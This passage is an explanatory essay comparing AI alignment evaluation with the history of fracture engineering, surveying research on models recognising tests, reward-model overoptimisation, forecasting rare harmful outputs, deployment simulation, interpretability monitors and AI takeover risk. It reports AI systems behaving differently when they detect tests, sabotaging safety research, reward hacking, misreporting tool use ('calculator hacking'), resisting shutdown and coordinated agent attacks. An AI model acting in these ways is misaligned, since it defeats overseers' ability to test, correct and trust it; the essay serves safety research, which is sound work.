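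The simplest way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. The measurement had a hidden bias, because all the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models to be from real use.

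An ability to recognise tests when asked is not the same as thinking about them unprompted. Researchers therefore also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The rates vary enormously:

- Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Li and colleagues cite it, has them rising from 20 to 80 percent over the course of training.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives about 9 percent in one alignment test.
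- In a study of how models respond to hints about users' preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found less than 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

These figures come from different tests and different models, so they cannot be ranked. They are also minimums. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down.

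A model's internal activity might reveal an awareness of being tested that its answers don't mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 94 percent of each model's answers contained no hint of awareness, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers did. Artificially strengthening the signal made remarks about testing more common in most of the models they tried, so the signal does have something to do with awareness.

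It is also unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it made little difference to open models' answers. Awareness can make a model behave better if it suspects an alignment test, or worse if it thinks nothing in a simulation is real.

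The most common response to models recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and working environment of a commercial programming assistant. When they ran ordinary tasks in it, even the best of four models could distinguish the transcripts from real use only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when they gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, the transcripts still looked more like tests than transcripts of real use did. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a tempting opportunity to do harm is suspicious in itself. The researchers found no sabotage, but said they might have missed a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

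Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, given an incident in which a model said that real people were simulated. But the recommendation does not help with a model that passes its tests, and developers need to establish that a model passes before they release it.

### Shared tests

Some test materials are now widely used. Vaid's faulty problems came from ImpossibleBench, a public set that Yudelson and Ivanov also used to measure cheating. AISI used Petri, an open tool in which one AI model simulates the users and surroundings of another, along with Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Yudelson and Ivanov used both as well. Fracture researchers shared less in the 1950s, when each laboratory tested sheet metal in its own way.

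Shared tests have not yet produced consistent results. The clearest success is that another laboratory replicated the original insecure-code result on GPT-4o. But Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, while Yudelson and Ivanov used a similar method and produced broad misalignment in the larger one. On Anthropic's six tests, three groups found strong, patchy and almost no misbehaviour. They had trained different models in different ways, so the disagreement may come from the models and not the tests. The tests also differed slightly, because Golechha and colleagues had changed the grading so that gibberish and confused answers did not count as misaligned.

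To separate these causes, several laboratories could run one test on the same copy of a model, much as fatigue laboratories have tested specimens from a single batch of metal. This would be cheap, and it would also show how much the results depend on the judges scoring the answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI judges score the same 100 answers, the judges agreed only moderately, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even high agreement does not guarantee a good test. The DeceptionBench paper, which introduced a set of tests for dishonesty, reported 97 percent agreement with human graders, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18 percent of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

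A public test also becomes less informative once developers train on its problems, because a good score may show only that the model has learned them. *Shallow Beliefs* already describes using ImpossibleBench as a training environment. Methods tuned to one model may not work well on another. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen because it worked well on GPT-4.1 could underestimate other models' ability to recognise tests, so they select new questions for each model. They also collect new transcripts every time.

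ASTM's committee took eleven years to propose a toughness standard, and the steels it began with were still in use by then. In April 2026, AISI published evidence that its realistic test environment could pass for ordinary use with the models of the time. By November, AISI's researchers had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July attack.

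## Measurements that forecast AI misbehaviour, 2022–2026

A test result applies to the model tested, and a newer model can make the test useless within months. Engineers overcame a similar limit with the stress intensity factor, K, which let them apply a measurement from a small specimen to a ship's deck or a wing. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several measurements that might similarly carry over from small models to large ones, from a short test to months of use, or from training data to the finished model. Each can be judged by what the researchers measured, what they forecast, whether they checked the forecast on cases they had not used to fit it, and where it fails.

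### Optimising against an imperfect score

The earliest of these measurements dealt with reward hacking. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

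Their measure of optimisation was the KL divergence, which starts at zero and grows as the model's answers become less like the ones it used to give. The simplest method they tried was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the change in the gold score, R, was close to

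R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, α sets how fast the answers improve at first and β how strongly further optimisation harms them. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment again with n up to 60,000. This was an advance prediction, but the extrapolation was shorter than the increase in n suggests, because d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The constants α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made it possible to predict the peak score for a given size.

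The constants showed no such clear pattern when the amount of training data changed. A more serious problem was that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. Two models with the same divergence can therefore differ considerably, and Gao and colleagues advised against using divergence to compare methods. They also warned that their laws might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

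Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods well, with GPT-4 judging the answers. But a quadratic in d, the same kind of curve as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Crack-growth researchers had the same problem in the 1950s, when plots of the data gave reasonably straight lines under several contradictory laws.

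Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula instead of choosing one to fit. They treated the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The best of n draws is typically about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and the divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n. Quality should therefore rise at first with the square root of the divergence, as it had in the 2022 experiments. But a developer can only recognise better answers as far as the preference data allow. With M comparisons and a divergence of D, the gain cannot exceed

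σ√(2 min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once D passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling without more data, and even a lot more data raises it slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 percent.

In experiments over that range, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 percent, too small a difference to choose between them. For two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. Aouad and colleagues still used a gold model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted ready-made answers instead of training a language model. Their bound also does not give the rate at which quality falls after the peak.

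### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A test can also miss a failure just because the failure is rare. A longer wire is weaker because it is more likely to contain a bad flaw. Similarly, a larger set of prompts is more likely to contain one that makes a model misbehave. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set than the one they had tested.

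A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses in every trial may still have a p of one in 10,000, which makes it possible to forecast failures before anyone has seen one.

They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

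log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the probability Q(n) that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and convert back:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q by the same fraction.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third, to about 2.67, for one prompt in 10,000, and by a third again, to about 1.78, for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then elicit the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time (10^−1.78). Someone who sent that prompt 100 times would have about an 80 percent chance of getting the behaviour at least once, even though the test would probably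 have shown no failures.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the true one-in-1,000 value were 10^−4.5, about a third of the value used, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall to 0.3 percent, about a sixth of the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that tried to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for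 the tail method.

Those figures are for the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but usually tiny. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key fact. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also varied the standing instructions given to another Claude model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average in cases where no instructions in the test set had made a bad answer the more likely one. The simpler method was off by 0.18 in those cases, so the tail mattered less here.

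All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, but popular models handle billions of prompts a day. Researchers must also fit a new line for each new model.

### Replaying real conversations

The strongest evidence so far that a forecast can match real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one model, removed the last reply, and had a model due for release write a new one. An automatic grader counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After the release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in the same categories in real conversations with the new model.

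Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

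Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, but overall it did not. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but worse in most of the others. This is a weakness because a developer does not know in advance which rates will change.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The simulated rates were still wrong, so the conversations were not the main problem. The simulated tools and software differed from the real ones, and without this difference the largest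 error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. An engineer who had tested steel at the wrong temperature could correct the mistake in much the same way.

Replaying conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9 percent of the examples in each group of ordinary tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

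Programming agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the result of each action. When that model could consult the original files and records of similar actions, a judge could not tell the simulated work from the real work. With neither, the simulated work fooled the judge only 11.6 percent of the time.

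Replaying one million conversations cannot reliably reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The method also depends on new users behaving much like old ones. A replay of ordinary chats would have given little warning of the Hugging Face attack, which began in a security test with impossible tasks.

### Forecasting from the training data

Simulation requires a finished model, but forecasting misbehaviour from the training data would let developers correct the data before training. Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, are one way to do this. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a character trait corresponds to a direction among these numbers, and that software can find the direction from a description of the trait alone.

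*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes persona vectors for a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, such as sycophancy, a second model wrote five pairs of instructions, one telling Llama to show the trait and the other to show its opposite. The persona vector is the average of Llama's activations under the first kind of instruction minus the average under the second. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the activations as the model runs weakens the trait. The vector can also be used to forecast the effect of training. If the answers in a proposed training set lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own answers do, training on them should make the model more sycophantic.

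Persona vectors are a promising kind of measurement because they concern the model's internal state and not just its answers. But a persona vector has meaning only in the model it came from, because other models arrange their activations differently. A developer therefore cannot measure the vector in a small model and apply it directly to a large one. Someone also has to think of the trait beforehand.

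Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether forecasts carry over to stronger models. They trained 17 models on combinations of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict whether training would increase a particular misbehaviour more than harmless data did. To make the test difficult, they held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, and fitted their method only to the rest.

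Simply asking leading AI models for a forecast worked badly. The best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.45. Chen and colleagues did better by having an AI model read the data and rate how strongly the data encouraged the behaviour in question and misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often weaker models had shown the behaviour after training and how often the new model already showed it. This method scored 0.80 on the models and datasets they had kept back, and about the same when they chose at random which to keep back.

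The forecasts are still fairly weak for individual cases. Misbehaviour increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always forecasting a probability of 22 percent would give an average squared error of about 0.17. The new method's error was 0.134. The method relied mostly on the rating for misbehaviour in general, which fits the finding that narrow bad training can cause broad misalignment. But this is a statistical association, and there is no theory of when it should fail.

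Chen and colleagues also used the method to remove suspicious examples from a real training set. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, and none of the training used reinforcement learning, which OpenAI suspects contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

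Some researchers have tried to forecast what kind of failure to expect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a "hot mess". They run a model at least 30 times on most questions and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

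Suppose a model's code passes a test in nine runs out of ten. Its error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90 percent. If the code passes only once in ten runs, the incoherence is 10 percent. For a single pass-or-fail test, the incoherence always equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always fails therefore counts as coherent, even if it just lacks the ability to do the task. Low incoherence alone is not evidence that a model is pursuing a goal of its own.

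Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the more incoherent they were on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although their scores were similar. Model size had a less consistent effect. In one family of open models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, and that trend was noisy.

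From these results, they expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. The measurements are far too limited to establish this. The commercial models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which developers have long since surpassed, and the size comparison used models with at most 32 billion weights. The Hugging Face attack does not fit the forecast very well, since about 700 agents worked persistently towards the same unintended end, but it fits their conclusion that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

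### Looking for a deeper variable

These measurements mostly describe a network's behaviour, not its internal workings. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on their training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. They want a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its response to unfamiliar inputs.

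Their main example comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades. The theory compares possible solutions, meaning settings of the network's weights that fit the data. After n training examples, each solution has a cost of roughly

nℓ + λ log n,

and the solution with the lower cost is more probable. Here ℓ is the average error per example and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. A solution has a low λ if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well.

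Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has an error 0.01 higher per example than the intended one, but a λ that is lower by 10. With n examples, the simple solution is more probable as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which is true up to about 9,000 examples. After that, the intended solution is more probable. But if both fit the data equally well, more examples of the same kind make the simple one even more probable. This would explain how a model could learn a misaligned solution from data that contained no mistakes.

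As in Griffith's reasoning, two quantities grow at different rates and one eventually overtakes the other. Researchers can also estimate λ for a real network. However, most of the theory's results apply to an idealised form of learning, and the usual training methods do not necessarily find the theoretically most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that λ has been a useful guide to how structure develops in networks, but give no rule for calculating a rate of misbehaviour from λ.

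They acknowledge two objections, that alignment may not need such a theory and that the theory may be too hard to find. They reply that nobody should expect to handle a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical understanding of it. Engineering history partly supports the first objection, since boilers became much safer without a theory of fracture, though only after many explosions.

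Other researchers hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from this as its main aim. The team now prefers work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partial answers were needed more urgently. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

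Anthropic has had more success translating activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model turns activations into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Since training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases by other means. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

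Some researchers still seek a fuller explanation. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers who understand individual neurons might still be unable to predict what billions of them will do together.

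Anthropic's decision makes it look less likely that a complete explanation of AI misbehaviour will soon make it predictable, but fracture became predictable without a complete explanation. Irwin could measure the energy needed to extend a crack without knowing how the metal absorbed it, though he did need a quantity that summarised conditions at the crack tip. A monitor can detect some bad intentions as they arise, but it does not supply a comparable quantity for calculating which ones will lead to misbehaviour.

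### S–N curves or K

The over-optimisation laws are the closest to S–N curves. They give a curve of the right general shape, but its constants depend on the reward model and training method, so a developer with a new combination has to measure them again. The 2026 derivation gives a better reason to trust the shape than Basquin had for his power law. The line for rare behaviours also applies to only one model and one source of prompts. Within those limits, there is some mathematical support for extrapolating it, and it directly addresses the effect of greater exposure.

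OpenAI's simulation most resembles Gassner's fatigue tests, with users' recorded conversations in place of loads recorded in flight. It is probably the best forecast available for ordinary conversations, just as testing the actual component was for a wing spar. But the developer has to build the model before running the simulation, and the method is less useful if people start using the model for something new.

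The forecasts from training data come closest to doing what K does, because they had to work on new data and stronger models at the same time. But they are more like the Charpy test in their accuracy and their lack of an underlying theory. That test separated groups of ship plates fairly well but could not determine which crack would break a ship. Error-incoherence describes how failures vary but does not predict when a model will fail.

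None of these measurements is yet an equivalent of the stress intensity factor, K. Two AI models with the same value of such a measurement would misbehave equally often in the same situation, even if they differed in size and training. KL divergence fails this test because different training methods give different results at the same value. Persona vectors have no common scale for comparing two models. The local learning coefficient might pass, but it is roughly where Griffith's theory was for steel in the 1920s. The formula is plausible, but no one has shown how to use it to predict the relevant failures.

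## Whether alignment can learn from failure in time, and what it could build

After every fracture, people could still examine the pieces and build a better ship or aircraft. Alignment researchers worry most about a failure that nobody could investigate, because AI systems would have permanently taken control from people.

### One attempt

In *Irretrievability* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a problem "oneshot" if a bad enough failure leaves no chance to try again. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and opposes using anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

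His examples come from outside AI. In 1982 controllers on Earth sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update to fix the mistake. The AI equivalent would be a model that stopped its developers from retraining it or shutting it down.

NASA lost a later probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and tested this one on the ground, but no ground test reproduced eleven months in space.

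Yudkowsky argues that AI developers face a wider gap of the same kind. They have to learn how to survive an AI that could kill everyone by experimenting on AIs that could not. An AI that reasons well will also know whether it is able to kill everyone. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Yudkowsky accepts that experiments teach something, and he thinks the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the earlier probes. But he argues that these experiments will not teach enough, especially as nobody understands the inside of an AI nearly as well as NASA understood space.

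These examples are mostly failures, but people do sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the example of the moon landing, which engineers practised for in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith separates the claim that the first dangerous attempt has to succeed from the claim that nobody can learn enough from safer cases beforehand. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Developers might, for instance, catch an AI trying and failing to take over.

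He also doubts that a single AI will inevitably become able to take over by itself, since people could keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. A group of AIs that could take over together would be harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AIs to guard against others.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, took a similar position earlier. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but expected researchers to learn a lot from trial and error before it. He thought institutions were the greater difficulty. Companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. The makers of the Polaris rocket, by contrast, had to deal with fracture because their motor cases burst in testing.

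In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Sam Marks describes the problem as a series of rounds. Each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and work on weaker AIs can lower it. The rounds end either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest. An example with invented figures shows how much the quality of preparation matters. If there are five rounds with a 10 percent risk in each, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If preparation cuts the risk in each round to 2 percent, the total falls to about 10 percent.

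### How much carries over

Most people in this dispute therefore agree that early experiments teach something and that a late failure could be final. They disagree about how much carries over from weaker AIs to stronger ones, and another commenter points out that Yudkowsky's post does not settle this. Fracture engineers have long faced the same problem, which they call similitude, in judging whether results from a test specimen apply to a full structure.

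*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an example of experience that did not carry over to a new machine. Decades of work with steam pumps had taught nobody about brakes, because pumps stay in place. When Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. A reader replied that a new problem can appear at any step without being likely at every step, particularly if the last few steps went well. That is fair, but people working on steam pumps could have made the same argument before Cugnot built his vehicle.

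Researchers could measure some of this. In one study already described, forecasts fitted to weaker models worked fairly well on more capable ones. Repeating the study with each new generation of models would show whether accuracy falls as the gap in capability widens. A steep fall would support Yudkowsky's view, while a shallow one would support Marks's. Neither result would settle the matter, because none of the tested models would have been able to take over. Engineers also have to go beyond their tests, but they can calculate when K will stop working, which alignment researchers cannot do for any of their measurements.

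### Failures that stay hidden

Learning from lesser failures also requires someone to notice them. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not find out that the spare is flat until they need it. In a refinery, a furnace's fuel valve may be stuck open for years without doing harm, until the furnace malfunctions and someone has to cut off the fuel.

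A test that tempts a model to deceive its developers can reveal a failure. But if the developers then train the model to pass that test, the training rewards recognising the test and cheating on it as much as it rewards honesty. A model that learns to cheat still has the failure, and the test no longer detects it. The models trained on a mixture of good and bad data had a similar hidden fault, which the standard questions missed.

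De Havilland made a comparable mistake when it ran its fatigue test on a Comet cabin that strength tests had already altered. British rules later required a fresh cabin for fatigue tests. AI developers could likewise keep a set of tests that they never train against, though this would help less with a model that can recognise even unfamiliar tests.

Even a clear warning may not prevent a failure. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In 2018 the director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it might then fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent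 change in strain. The company made a few more dives, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

Warning signs can be useful even without a theory of which readings are dangerous, so the page goes a bit too far in concluding that they are of little use. A rule set in advance, such as no more dives after a permanent change until someone has scanned the hull, could have saved the people on board. Boiler inspectors condemned cracked plates long before anyone could calculate a critical crack length. But rules like this cause many false alarms, and a company under commercial pressure will want to dismiss them. A theory would make the real alarms harder to dismiss.

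Developers might use several safeguards at once to make up for missing theory, but how much this reduces the risk depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares two extreme cases for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they all fail under the same conditions. The paper tentatively finds that many current alignment techniques would fail under some of the same conditions, including a jump in AI capability beyond the level at which the techniques work.

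### The time available

The Paris law was first published 124 years after Albert's chain tests. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a very pessimistic list of difficulties in alignment, but he did not call any of them impossible "if we had 100 years".

Few forecasters expect that long. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he later put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

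Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects to wait longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AIs will speed up AI research explosively within three years without needing more computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is only about fourteen years away. These are personal judgements, and nobody has tested the reasoning behind them on similar earlier cases.

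That would be about as long as it took to go from Irwin's first work on brittle fracture in 1946 to the paper Paris and his colleagues had written by 1959. Three years is closer to the time between the *Schenectady* breaking in two and the Board of Investigation reporting that the epidemic of ship fractures was under control. Engineers made the ships much safer in that time without a theory. If Christiano is right, alignment researchers should probably aim for the equivalent of crack arrestors first.

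Alignment may not need the century that fatigue took, though. Fairbairn needed about three months to apply a million loads, and Griffith's theory went almost unused for thirty years. AI researchers can run thousands of trials in a day. Agreeing on standards, passing laws and hiring investigators will be harder to speed up.

Slowing AI development would also give alignment researchers more time. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly a year. Otherwise a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. He admits that few people share this view. The MIRI essay gives a very rough guess that an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction ten to a hundred times less likely, and that a massive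 investment in alignment research would reduce the risk by another factor of ten.

### Keeping failed models and counting their use

Some of what helped the ship investigators would be quick to copy. An AI version of the Coast Guard's order on fractured steel could go beyond current reporting laws. For five years after any incident above an agreed severity, it could require the developer to keep the exact model, saved versions from its training, the software around it and complete logs. Approved researchers would run experiments on them at a secure site and publish their conclusions.

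Storage would cost very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. The logs could be much larger, but most of the money would still go on staff and on computing for the experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute has already shown the value of such work by restarting Mythos 5 from the point just before its attack.

The main objection is that a stored model can be stolen. Constantin reports Christiano saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers could keep the copies encrypted and offline, with the key split between the company and the investigators. This would slow experiments down, but deleting the model would make them impossible.

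Exposure counts would need even less preparation, because companies already know how much people use their models. AI companies could report how many tasks their agents carried out each quarter, as airlines do with flights, and how many incidents occurred. They could sort the tasks by type and by how much the agent could do without approval.

A simple statistical rule shows why the size of the count matters. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Three million tasks without a serious incident therefore rule out, at that confidence, rates above about one in a million. That could still mean a thousand serious incidents a month for a company whose agents carry out a billion tasks a month. The rule also assumes that future tasks will be like past ones and that someone would have noticed any failure, so it does not limit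 the rate of hidden failures.

If companies consider their usage figures commercially sensitive, they could give them to an independent body that publishes only the incident rates. A harder problem is that closer monitoring finds more incidents, so careful companies would look worse. Companies would therefore have to report how much of the activity they checked, and outsiders would need to recheck a sample.

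### Forecasts made in advance

For years, rival laws of crack growth all seemed to work because each researcher plotted the data in a way that suited his own law. Blind prediction contests could prevent this in alignment research. Before releasing a model, a developer would describe its training and ask teams to predict, for example, how often it will tamper with the tests in 100,000 programming tasks. The teams would register their predictions, and the developer would publish the actual rates after a month of use.

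A fair score would be the number of factors of ten by which a forecast missed. Someone who predicted 1 case in 100,000 would score 1 if the real figure was 10 in 100,000, and 0 if the forecast was exactly right. The organisers should also enter a forecast of no change from the previous model, since OpenAI's simulation did not beat that forecast overall. OpenAI came close to this design with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, but it was the only entrant and used its own grader to score the results.

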